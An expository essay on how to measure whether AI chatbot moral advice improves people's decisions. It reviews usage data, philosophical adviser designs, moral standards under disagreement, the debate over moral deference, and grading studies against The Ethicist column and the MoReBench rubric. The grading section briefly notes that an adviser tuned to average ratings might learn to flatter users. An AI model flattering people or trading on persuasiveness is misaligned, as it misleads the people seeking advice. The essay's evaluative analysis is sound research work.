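# Measuring Whether AI Moral Advice Improves People's Decisions

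## AI moral advice and what it would mean for it to improve a decision

AI moral advice is guidance from an AI system about what a person ought to do, such as whether to report a colleague, whether to keep an old promise, or which of two siblings should apologize. An AI adviser is any AI system that people consult for this guidance. Almost all AI advisers are now chatbots that run on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a large language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it further to answer questions. People ask these chatbots ethical questions even though their makers did not design them as ethics tools, and experiments show that the answers can change what people judge to be right.

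Influence is any change in a judgment or choice that advice causes. An adviser can influence someone by talking them out of a cruel plan or into one. Improvement is a change that makes the decision better by a stated standard, which is a rule for ranking one decision above another. A well-run experiment can establish influence by itself, but to establish improvement, researchers also need a standard, and people disagree about which one to use.

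### What people ask

How common moral questions are depends on what one counts. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6 percent of these, the user wanted to know what to do in their own life. Health and wellness made up 27 percent of that group, careers 26 percent, relationships 12 percent and personal finance 11 percent. Ethics was a separate category and shared the remaining quarter with parenting, law, spirituality and personal development. The ethics category probably understates how often moral questions came up, because each conversation was classified only by its most prominent topic. A question about whether to leave a sick partner, for example, probably counted as relationships.

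Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, looked at the form of users' questions instead of their topic. They used a language model to sort public prompts by whether the user wanted a ruling or help in reaching one. A user who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" wants a ruling, while one who asks what might bear on the fairness of the criticism keeps the judgment for themselves. The sample included 60,376 prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and 8,526 from ThoughtTrace, a set from 2026. The two sets are well over a year apart, so they do not form one series. When users wanted help understanding someone or judging whether conduct was appropriate, more than 90 percent of the prompts in each set asked for a ruling. When they were choosing what to do, about 45 percent did.

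It is less clear whether this habit is growing. Cheng and colleagues found no significant change in the overall share of ruling-type prompts in WildChat. They also studied chat histories donated by 52 volunteers, which contained about 140,000 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. Among a given volunteer's personal questions, the odds that a question was a request for a ruling, a decision or a ready-made message rose by about 40 percent a year. The volunteers were regular users who already took personal matters to a chatbot, so the trend may not hold for the general public. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the kind of request they made most often.

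That last finding should lower confidence in surveys, which rely on what people remember. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 27 percent of US adults said they use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of those, 53 percent said they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people, or about one in seven US adults overall.

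People who ask chatbots for moral advice differ from those who don't, even before they receive any. Zheng, Law and colleagues, in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 US adults in March and September 2025 about how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot. In both samples, more religious people asked more often. The correlation with prayer and attendance at services was 0.31 in the first sample and 0.33 in the second, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. A general habit of consulting others accounted for most of the link, since the more religious participants also took moral questions more often to 13 other, non-religious sources. The belief that chatbots are moral authorities accounted for a smaller part. One-off surveys cannot show that religion causes people to ask chatbots, but because the two groups already differ, simply comparing their decisions could give a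 misleading estimate of the advice's effect.

### Two designs for a moral adviser

Philosophers were designing AI moral advisers some years before chatbots could discuss ethics. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, start from ordinary failures, such as when someone who cares about the environment throws a cup in the wrong bin because they don't know what it is made of or where the bin's contents end up. Their adviser would take the person's own principles, gather the facts, and return the option that fits those principles best. It is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer makes judgments that apply to everyone, whereas the adviser's judgments depend on the user's values: if you care about animal suffering, then you ought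 to eat at that restaurant. Because few people could write out their moral theory on request, the adviser might ask users questions to learn the values it then applies.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that this leaves the person too passive. The user chooses some values and accepts or rejects a verdict, without needing to understand how the values lead to it. If the machine stopped working, the user might decide no better than before. The arrangement also would not push the user to reconsider the values. In Lara and Deckers's alternative, the user answers first, and the system then probes whether the factual premises are true, whether the argument is coherent, whether its key terms are clear, and how the conclusion compares with the main positions in ethics. The system might also warn that the user is short of sleep.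 The user makes the final decision. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, restates the aim as improving people's capacity to decide reflectively, rather than directly changing their behaviour.

The disagreement matters for measurement because the two designs call for different tests. An evaluator could test the verdict-giving adviser while it is running, by comparing people's choices with the principles they stated beforehand. The most informative test of the Socratic adviser would be how people decide after it is switched off. Present chatbots match neither design closely. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, describe full artificial moral advisers as still a theoretical possibility, but note that ChatGPT already gives advice on moral dilemmas. A chatbot can give a verdict or ask questions, and the prompts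 that Cheng and colleagues sorted suggest that users mostly want a verdict on matters of judgment.

### From advice to consequences

Four steps lead from a chatbot's reply to any good that comes of it. Suppose a friend has overpaid someone by £200 for a shared holiday and has not noticed. The chatbot replies that the person should own up (advice given). The person comes to agree (advice followed). The person pays the money back or keeps it (decision made). If the person repays it, the friend has the £200 again, and the friendship is better or worse for the conversation (consequences).

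Each step can fail even when the previous one succeeds. Giubilini and Savulescu offer a useful explanation, which is that people have limits in how they process information, make judgments and act. Advice may supply a missing fact and correct a biased judgment without reducing weakness of will.

An invented example shows how advice can change people's judgments without changing their decisions. Two hundred people are in the position of the overpaid friend. Researchers randomly assign 100 of them to consult an AI adviser and the other 100 to think alone. In a questionnaire afterwards, 80 of the advised people say they believe they ought to return the money, compared with 50 of the others, which is a very strong effect on judgment. A month later, bank records show that 45 people in each group have returned it, so the effect on decisions is zero. Perhaps the 30 extra people whom the advice persuaded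 had already spent the money. A researcher who used only one of these measures would conclude either that the advice had succeeded or that it had done nothing, depending on the measure.

Most of the usage data covers only the very start of this chain or what comes before it. Cheng and colleagues measured what people asked for, but not whether they followed the answers. Anthropic also had the replies and could grade them, but acknowledged that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Transcripts do occasionally contain signs of agreement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) describes long conversations in which users asked "am I doing the right thing" about their spending, dating or drug use, and answered the model's verdicts with phrases like "I'll do it". Those replies don't establish whether the users followed through.

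Satisfaction is not one of the links, though it is the easiest thing to ask about. More than half of the UK adults who had taken personal or relationship questions to AI found it more helpful than friends or family, according to Social Market Foundation polling described in Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. People could give that answer because the advice had helped them or merely because they had enjoyed hearing that they were in the right.

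### Improvement as a difference

The quantity that an evaluator wants can be written in one line:

Improvement = E[V(D₁)] − E[V(D₀)]

D₁ is the decision that a person makes with advice, and D₀ is the decision that the same person would make without it. V assigns each decision a value, and E is the average over everyone in the study. The formula gives the average value of people's advised decisions minus the average value of the same people's unaided decisions. V depends on a standard that the formula does not specify.

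Advice can change many decisions without improving them on average. Suppose it makes 40 people in 100 change their decision, and 20 of the changes are for the better and 20 are equally for the worse. The average quality of the decisions is then the same with the advice as without it, so the measured improvement is zero, as it would be if everyone had ignored the advice.

The choice of V can even reverse the sign of the improvement. The standard example is the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Utilitarians judge only by consequences and favour the sacrifice in both versions, since five lives outweigh one. Deontologists also give weight to rights and duties, and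 may condemn the push as murder whatever good it does. Many people accept the switch but reject the push, where the death is the means of rescue rather than a side effect. Suppose an adviser persuades 30 people in 100 to push who would otherwise have refused. If V counts lives saved minus lives lost, each of those changes is worth 4 and the improvement is 1.2 lives per decision. If V gives 1 point to a decision that uses nobody's death as a means and 0 to any other, the same data give an improvement of −0.3.

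A second difficulty, unrelated to ethics, is that nobody makes the same decision both with and without advice, so either D₁ or D₀ is missing for each person. Researchers get round this by randomly assigning who receives the advice. Random assignment tends to spread prior differences, such as the habit of consulting others that Zheng and colleagues found, evenly across the groups, so the average of the unaided control group can stand in for what the advised people would have done alone. But someone without a chatbot might ring their sister instead of deciding alone, and a trial with an unaided group cannot show whether the chatbot gives better advice than she does.

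Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 520 people to discuss a personal decision with a partner labeled "AI" or "human". People with the "AI" partner asked for rulings, decisions or scripts in 20.0 percent of their messages, compared with 11.1 percent for the others. But the "human" was also a language model, instructed to play a person, so its manner of replying may account for some of the gap. Random assignment does not show which part of a treatment caused an effect. Cheng and colleagues preregistered the experiment by publicly filing their plan in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to try many analyses and publish the one that came out well.

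In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed 198 people pairs of chatbot replies, one that decided for the user and one that did not. Participants asked which reply they preferred chose the less directive one about 46 percent of the time, while those asked which would help them "develop their own interpretation" chose it 53 percent of the time. The difference was 7.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.1 to 12.9. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed such an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, but it includes both barely noticeable and considerable differences.

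The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around their group's average. Here d was 0.39, which implies a standard deviation of about 19 points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because d has no units, it can be used to compare studies with quite different questionnaires, but it doesn't show whether a higher score on a questionnaire is better. A d of 0.39 on agreement with an adviser measures the adviser's influence, which would count as an improvement only if agreeing with that adviser made the decisions better.

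## Choosing a standard when people disagree about what is right

Showing that advice has improved a decision requires an assumption about what makes one decision better than another. But that assumption can be much weaker than a full list of right answers, and weaker still when the aim is only to show that an adviser has made people's decisions worse.

### Why a measurement needs a moral premise

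To calculate improvement, an evaluator has to choose V, the value of each decision, which requires a view on what people ought to do. Collecting more data doesn't remove the need for this judgment. A researcher with bank records and ten years of interviews could describe everything that followed when someone repaid a friend's £200 or kept it, but would still have to judge whether repaying was better.

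Measures that look neutral also rest on moral assumptions. Scoring advice by the happiness it produces means assuming that happiness is what matters, and adding up the scores means assuming that everyone's happiness counts equally. Scoring people by how well they act on their own principles avoids judging those principles, but it means assuming that acting on them is good whatever they are, which is hard to accept when the principles are cruel.

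This argument shows that a measurement needs a moral premise, but not that the premise must be one that people dispute. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, holds that almost everyone, including people who behave badly, has basic moral knowledge, such as that there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring others and in favour of keeping promises. Two people who will never agree about abortion probably agree that a nurse should not steal from patients.

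Agreement of this kind supports a partial ranking, which puts some pairs of decisions in order and leaves other pairs unranked. Take the people whose disagreement an evaluator wants to respect, and let each of them have their own V. Advice improves decisions by a shared standard if

E[V(D₁)] − E[V(D₀)] > 0 for every V in the set.

Judges who disagree about what is right can still agree that advice helped. Suppose 100 people consult an adviser. Because of the advice, 12 of them hand in a lost wallet they would otherwise have kept, and 10 break a minor promise to do more good elsewhere. Two judges score each change +1 if they think it is for the better and −1 if they think it is for the worse. Both approve of handing in the wallets. One cares only about consequences and also approves of the broken promises, for a total of +22. The other condemns the broken promises, for a total of +2. Both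 totals are positive, so the judges agree that the advice helped. If 20 people had broken promises, the totals would have been +32 and −8, and the judges would have disagreed. Only the signs have to match, so the judges don't need a common unit of moral value.

The weakness of this approach is that the result depends on who is included in the set. If it includes someone who admires theft, even the wallet cases stop counting. If it excludes everyone who disagrees with the evaluator, the standard is in effect a fixed list of the evaluator's own answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. They propose checking whether a model's verdict falls within an acceptable range, whether it has adequate reasons behind it, and whether the model treats similar cases alike. They think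 a single true answer is unattainable except in extreme cases, although three quarters of the 69 evaluations they reviewed compared models with some reference answer. Someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, but this is a smaller commitment than a verdict on every case, and evaluators can publish the limits they chose so that readers who disagree can recalculate the results.

### Finding a judge without knowing the answers

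An evaluator might instead try to find a person with reliable moral judgment and grade the adviser against that person's judgment. In 2007 Cholbi described an obstacle to this, the credentials problem. Moral experts don't need another expert's advice, and the non-experts who do need it know too little to tell whether a supposed expert's advice on a complicated case is correct. So even if moral experts exist, the people who need their advice cannot identify them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to move a dying parent into a hospice has this problem, and the researcher who grades the reply may well have it too.

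Laypeople can usually check whether experts in other fields are reliable without sharing their expertise. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *Sarah McGrath*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath explains that you don't have to be a meteorologist to check a weather app, because you can go outside and see if it is raining. Nor do you need to understand shoemaking to notice which cobbler's shoes last. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, give different answers to many moral questions, and McGrath sees no comparable way to check their answers. We would have to use our own moral judgment to decide between them, so the check would not be independent.

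McGrath treats this as a difference of degree. Unrest in a society is some evidence of injustice, so moral views do get a little feedback from events. People can also build up a record with each other. If you and I have often disagreed, and on reflection I have usually come to agree with you, I have some reason to think you are right this time too. Researchers could collect such a record for an AI adviser by logging disagreements and asking users about them a year later. But a merely persuasive adviser would build up the same record, particularly if users kept talking to it during the year. The record is evidence that the adviser is right only if people's later judgments are better than their earlier ones for reasons other than the adviser's influence.

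Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, suggests looking for signs of error instead of signs of expertise. McGrath herself accepts that abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over that of their opponents, since money from the slave trade probably distorted the opponents' views. We can see this without an independent check on morality, because financial interests also distort judgment on other questions. False information and bad arguments count against a view in the same way. McGrath asks for a live controversy in which one side clearly depends on such things, and Sherman tentatively argues for two, same-sex marriage and equality between the sexes. An evaluator could use this method to show, for example, that an adviser's verdict rests on a false claim about a medicine, but the verdict might still be right.

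Sherman also points out that if everyone's judgment counts equally, large majorities win. Sherman doubts that human cloning is inherently wrong, but a 2014 Gallup poll found that most Americans thought it was. Treating them all as equals would require Sherman to become confident that they are right. An evaluator who builds an answer key by polling the public also commits to counting everyone's judgment equally.

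A much older proposal avoids both polls and known experts. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, describes competent moral judges without mentioning their verdicts. They need only normal intelligence, an average intelligent person's general knowledge and the facts of the case. They look for reasons on both sides, remain willing to reconsider and try to allow for their own prejudices. They also understand the interests in conflict, through experience or imagination, and appraise each as carefully as if it were their own. Rawls left out the verdicts because he wanted to support moral principles by showing that they match what competent judges decide, and that support would be circular if people counted as competent because they accepted those principles.

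Even a competent judge's verdict counts only under certain conditions. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the outcome, must have given everyone concerned a chance to speak, and must feel sure of the answer. Other competent judges, at other times and places, must mostly decide similar cases the same way. If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest cannot decide, none of their verdicts counts. An evaluator who followed these rules would have to discard the footbridge dilemma because it is hypothetical and because people disagree about it.

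McGrath has a strong objection to a similar list by Singer, on which moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories and the relevant facts, and have time to reflect. McGrath argues that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that philosophy professors who meet every condition contradict one another. Rawls largely avoids the problem of contradiction because he throws out the cases on which competent judges split, but his procedure then gives no answer in those cases and again produces only a partial ranking. It also relies on a moral premise, though a widely shared one, that judges should appraise a stranger's interests as carefully as their own. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, complains that the outcome is more doctrinaire than a method advertised as objective should allow. Rawls's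 list is still quite practical for recruiting raters. Researchers can choose people with no stake in the case, give them the facts and both sides of the story, and drop the cases on which they disagree.

### Five standards and one laptop

The table compares five standards an evaluator might adopt. Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of their own decision after time, more information and further thought.

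| Standard | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on uncontroversial cases | Where nearly everyone agrees, they are probably right | It leaves out the hard cases, and a consensus can be wrong |
| Consistency | Similar cases call for similar decisions, and the evaluator can tell which cases are similar | A person can be consistently cruel |
| Quality of the deliberation | Informed and impartial thinking tends to produce better decisions | Careful people reach opposite conclusions |
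| Reflective endorsement | People judge their decisions better in hindsight | People make excuses for themselves, and an adviser can shape their later views |
| Effects on those affected | Consequences determine which decision is better, and the evaluator can compare one person's gain with another's loss | Rights and promises count only through their effects, and luck can make a reckless choice look good |

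Agreement on uncontroversial cases is perhaps the easiest of these standards to defend and the least informative. Cholbi remarks that we have little need of experts in adding single-digit numbers. Likewise, an adviser that does not recommend theft has shown only that it can tell users what they already know.

In this invented case, the standards lead to different judgments of the same decision. Nadia promises to sell her old laptop to her cousin for £300. Before he collects it, a stranger offers £400. Without advice, she would have kept her promise out of habit, but an AI adviser tells her to take the higher offer, and she does.

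If we judge her decision by how many people agree with it, the advice made it worse. Nearly everyone accepts that promises matter, and we can suppose that nine in ten people think £100 is too little to justify breaking this one.

Nadia's decision does better on consistency with her own past views. For years she has said that a sale isn't a sale until money changes hands, and she didn't complain when a seller backed out on her for the same reason. But her decision fails Kant's test of consistency, which is whether you could will that everyone act on your principle. Pierson and Gibert illustrate the test with someone who breaks promises whenever it suits them. If everyone did that, nobody would trust a promise, so nobody could make one.

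She deliberated well, which was certainly better than acting from habit. She asked for the case against selling to the stranger, found out what her cousin would have to pay elsewhere, imagined herself in his place and slept on it.

The advised decision does badly on reflective endorsement, because three months later Nadia knows how hurt her cousin was and says she would not make the same decision again.

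Judged by its effects, Nadia's decision does well, at least in money. She is £100 better off. Her cousin loses £20 because he pays £320 for an equivalent machine. The stranger, who would have paid up to £450, gains £50. The total gain is £130. An evaluator who counts the cousin's hurt feelings as a loss of more than £130 would find a net loss.

So the advice made the decision better by three standards and worse by two, if consistency means consistency with Nadia's own views. Counting the standards on each side would not settle whether the decision improved, because giving them equal weight is another moral premise.

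A majority vote among people has its own problem. Snoswell and colleagues warn that when an evaluator pools many people's judgments, the pooled view may well contradict itself. Nadia's case is enough to show how. Suppose that three people each answer three connected questions about it:

| | Did the promise bind her? | Would a binding promise outweigh the extra £100? | Must she sell to her cousin? |
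|---|---|---|---|
| Her aunt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her brother | Yes | No | No |
| Her neighbour | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, yet a majority says the promise bound her, a majority says it outweighs the money, and a majority says she need not keep it. An evaluator who used these majority answers as an answer key would penalize any adviser that correctly reasoned from the first two that she must keep the promise.

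### What contradictory advice can show

An evaluator can sometimes show that advice did harm without using any of the five standards. Suppose researchers describe Nadia's choice to 300 people and randomly divide them into three groups of 100. In the first group, which gets no advice, 50 people say they would sell to the stranger. In the second, an AI adviser recommends selling to the stranger, and 70 say they would. In the third, the same adviser recommends keeping the promise, and 35 say they would sell.

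Now assume only that one of the two choices is right and the other wrong. If keeping the promise is right, the advice to break it led 20 people in 100 into error. If selling to the stranger is right, the advice to keep the promise misled 15 in 100. The researchers don't know which of these happened, but they do know that in one of the groups the adviser misled at least 15 people in 100. With u for the share who sell unaided, a for the share who sell when advised to and b for the share who sell when advised not to, the minimum is

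min(a − u, u − b).

The same data cannot show that the advice improved decisions, because that depends on which choice is right. If keeping the promise is right, the adviser moved 15 people to the right choice and 20 away from it, a net loss of 2.5 for every 100 people advised. If selling is right, there is a net gain of the same size. Contradictory advice on the same case shows that at least some of the advice is wrong, but consistency doesn't show that advice is right, since an adviser that always recommended breaking promises would never contradict itself. Researchers have tried this design with contradictory advice from ChatGPT. A major advantage of the design is that a utilitarian and a Kantian can accept the finding without agreeing on the case.

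The inference does not hold when both options are permissible. If Nadia had made no promise, she could have sold to her cousin out of kindness or to the stranger for the money, and people who followed opposite advice would all have acted acceptably. An adviser that said either sale was obligatory would have been mistaken, but it would not have led anyone to do wrong. The argument therefore works best when both sides think there is an obligation but disagree about what it is.

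A relativist, who thinks the right answer depends on each person's own values, could also suggest that the people who followed the advice to sell had values that favoured selling, and that those who followed the opposite advice had values that favoured not selling. Such a close match would be surprising, but researchers could check for it by recording everyone's values before giving any advice.

### Whether deferring is a loss even when the verdict is right

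Some philosophers think that people can lose something even when they reach the right decision, if they reach it by deference, which means adopting a view because the adviser holds it rather than because one has weighed the reasons. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) takes the standard example from the philosopher Alison Hills. Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

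Eleanor's case differs from relying on someone for facts. A student who accepts a historian's view of which Nazi was the worst relies on the historian's knowledge of what each of them did. McGrath reserves the term "pure moral deference" for cases in which both people have the same facts and one trusts the other's moral judgment.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, accepts that Eleanor might gain knowledge in this way but argues that she does not gain understanding, which Hills defines as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why Nadia should keep her promise can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, both in this case and in similar ones. People usually develop these abilities by practice and cannot pick them up from a bare verdict. Hills thinks understanding matters partly because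 it helps people judge new cases, and partly because an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth. Hills does not object to advice that people assess critically.

Sliwa replies that relying on moral testimony is an everyday practice, which examples like Eleanor's make look exotic. For example, an engaged couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to contribute more to the wedding. The friend may well judge better than they can, because the couple have an interest in the answer. The friend may also be better at spotting unfairness, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. If the couple take the friend's word for it, they seem to do nothing wrong. Sliwa thinks cases like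 Eleanor's trouble us for reasons other than the reliance on testimony, such as a person's ignorance of basic morality or the controversy surrounding the question.

*Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills, grants that testimony gives people knowledge at best, but argues that being less than ideal does not make it bad. The paper adds that ignoring reliable advice would not obviously leave anyone with more understanding. Hills concedes much of this. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop should not try to copy them. Similarly, people with poor moral judgment may do better to find someone trustworthy and do as they say.

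In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) raise another worry, arguing that people who merely obey an AI adviser are no better morally than before because their motives are the same. McGrath's account of how motives change suggests otherwise. If I come to believe that I owe you more respect, my feelings and actions usually change as a result, even if I got the belief from someone else. This looks like an empirical disagreement, which researchers could test by checking whether people who took an adviser's word for something cared more about it a month later.

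Philosophers still disagree about how much of the case against moral deference holds up. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects the objections from understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy, but defends a moderate pessimism on other grounds. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, moral deference looks suspicious because it usually means deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than oneself. On that account, it would be sensible to defer to an AI adviser with better judgment, provided that one could tell its judgment was better, which is again the credentials problem.

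Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, consider deference to chatbots especially inappropriate because a language model produces text from statistical patterns without any commitment to truth. That seems the wrong test, since a weather app has no commitment to truth either, and people are right to rely on one with a good record. Chatbots lack a moral record that users can check. Landes, Francis and Everett are more convincing when they argue that a user who weighs the reasons in a reply does not need to trust its source. They add that people can give some weight to both the argument and its source.

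Sliwa and the other critics make it hard to believe that deference is always wrong, but Hills's point about new cases still holds, and researchers can quantify it. Suppose one adviser gives only verdicts, and raises the share of right decisions by 20 percentage points when people consult it and not at all when they don't. A second adviser explains more and persuades less, and raises the share by 10 points whether or not people consult it for a particular decision. For someone who consults an adviser on a fraction s of their decisions, the average gain is 20s points from the first and 10 points from the second, so the first does better only if s is more than one half. Anyone who values understanding for its own sake, as Hills does, would require a higher s before preferring the first adviser.

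## Grading the advice itself

The easiest way to evaluate an AI adviser is to grade what it writes, because nobody has to follow the advice or make a decision. Evaluators collect the adviser's replies to a set of moral problems, then either ask readers to rate the replies or check them against a rubric, a list of things a reply should and shouldn't do.

### Readers' ratings of an advice column

AI advice can be compared with the advice in newspaper columns. In The Ethicist, a weekly New York Times column, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters about moral problems. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) used 20 letters published between May and August 2023, including one from a man who had never told his spouse about a trust fund that paid him $25,000 a month. OpenAI's GPT-4 had finished training before the letters appeared, so it could not have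 memorized Appiah's answers. The researchers gave it one of his other replies as a style guide and had it answer each letter once. Its replies averaged 323 words, compared with 343 for his.

The raters were 100 people from an online survey platform, 90 MBA students and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). They did not know who had written the replies, and nobody told them that an AI was involved. They imagined that they had sent the letter themselves. Some rated the usefulness of one reply at a time from 1 to 7, while others read both replies and chose the more useful one.

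| Raters | Average rating, Appiah | Average rating, GPT-4 | Choices of GPT-4 over Appiah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 |

The ratings were nearly equal. When choosing directly, only the online participants had a clear preference, picking GPT-4 about 60 percent of the time. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reanalyses the same data and puts the figure at 59.6 percent. Its 95 percent confidence interval for the experts runs from roughly a third to three quarters of choices, so the study provides very little evidence about whether experts share the preference.

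The 2026 paper also reports a new, preregistered experiment with 642 online participants and the same 20 letters. One group read only the letters and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4 percent of the time. A second group read both replies with the sources labelled and found the AI's more useful 46.8 percent of the time. A third group read the replies without labels and found the AI's more useful 53.7 percent of the time.

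The jump from 27.4 to 46.8 percent is hard to interpret because the question changed along with the information. As Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, people first said whose advice they wanted and then which text was more useful. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled replies is cleaner because the texts were identical. Labelling alone lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points. The AI's 53.7 percent without labels doesn't show that people generally prefer its advice to Appiah's, since preferences varied so much from letter to letter that another 20 letters might have put him ahead.

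Dillion and colleagues published a larger comparison in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people in the United States rated advice by Appiah and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Nobody told them that some of the advice came from an AI, though they could often pick it out. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data overlapped in time with at least some of the letters, so it may already have seen Appiah's answers.

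### What the readers were responding to

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects to this whole approach in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. Appiah may have thought for a long time to reach an answer that a hurried reader finds hard to accept, and Marcus sees no reason to trust the average of many hurried readers over Appiah. The timings in the 2023 study support him. Online participants who compared replies took a median of 29 minutes to judge about ten letters and fill in a survey. That is less than three minutes for each letter and its two replies, which together ran to more than 650 words, so most people had time to read everything about once. The experts took about four minutes per letter.

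Marcus's objection undermines the claim that GPT-4 matches Appiah, but Appiah's answers still can't serve as an answer key, because other philosophers with equally good credentials would have answered some of the letters differently.

Readers' ratings may also reflect how well the advice was written. Terwiesch told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can persuade people that its advice is good. Appiah similarly attributes the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to broad training that has let it find a "cultural average", Terwiesch told Penn Today. In the study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its advantage. The same dispute arose over *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), in which 299 US adults preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations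 to those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that preference to style.

Researchers could separate style from substance by having GPT-4 write up Appiah's recommendation and reasons in its own prose, and having a human columnist do the same for GPT-4's. If readers still preferred the versions GPT-4 wrote, they would be responding to the writing.

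Hiding the source of advice does not completely remove its influence on ratings, because readers guess who wrote it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice from a Swedish newspaper column and from GPT-4. They could not tell which was which, but they gave higher ratings to the replies they believed an expert had written.

Averaging the ratings creates another problem, which Terwiesch and Meincke raise themselves. Suppose ten readers all give a safe reply a 5, while an unusual reply gets a 7 from five of them and a 1 from the other five. The safe reply averages 5 and the unusual one 4, even though the unusual one was extremely useful to half the readers and the other half could have ignored it. An adviser tuned to such averages would tend to tell people what most people already think. It might also learn to flatter, since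 users tend to prefer advice that takes their side.

### Scoring by rubric

A rubric replaces a reader's overall impression with many small checks. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with degrees or professional experience in moral philosophy to write rubrics for 1,000 moral problems. In 59 percent of the problems, the AI advises a person, such as someone wondering whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In the rest, the AI has to act on its own.

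Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, and the rubrics contain 23,018 in total. Each criterion should check only one thing. Its author gives it a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically detrimental. Some criteria check whether the AI identifies the relevant considerations, and others check whether it reasons clearly, weighs the considerations against each other, helps the person act, and avoids harmful or illegal advice. A second expert reviews the rubric and can change it.

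The score is the share of the total weight that a reply earns, ignoring minus signs:

Score = 100 × (weight of good points made + weight of bad points avoided) / total weight

Nadia promised to sell her laptop to her cousin, and then a stranger offered more. An invented rubric for her case might have four criteria: the reply mentions the promise (+3), asks what her cousin would have to pay elsewhere (+2), suggests asking him to release her from the promise (+2), and advises her to tell him that the laptop has broken (−3). The weights total 10, ignoring signs, and a reply earns the last 3 points by not advising the lie. A reply that mentions the promise and avoids the lie but omits the other two points therefore earns 6 of the 10 and scores 60. The method's main attraction when people disagree about the verdict is that this score is the same whether the reply concludes that she should keep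 her promise or break it.

Another language model marks the advice by answering yes or no for each criterion. Chiu and colleagues chose a fairly small one, GPT-oss-120b, after testing candidates against human experts on 7,176 response-criterion pairs. In its worst category, it scored 76 on F1, an accuracy measure on which 100 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost $156 to run, compared with $1.91 for GPT-oss-120b. Marking by rubric is therefore cheap, but the marker is inaccurate enough that small differences in score mean little.

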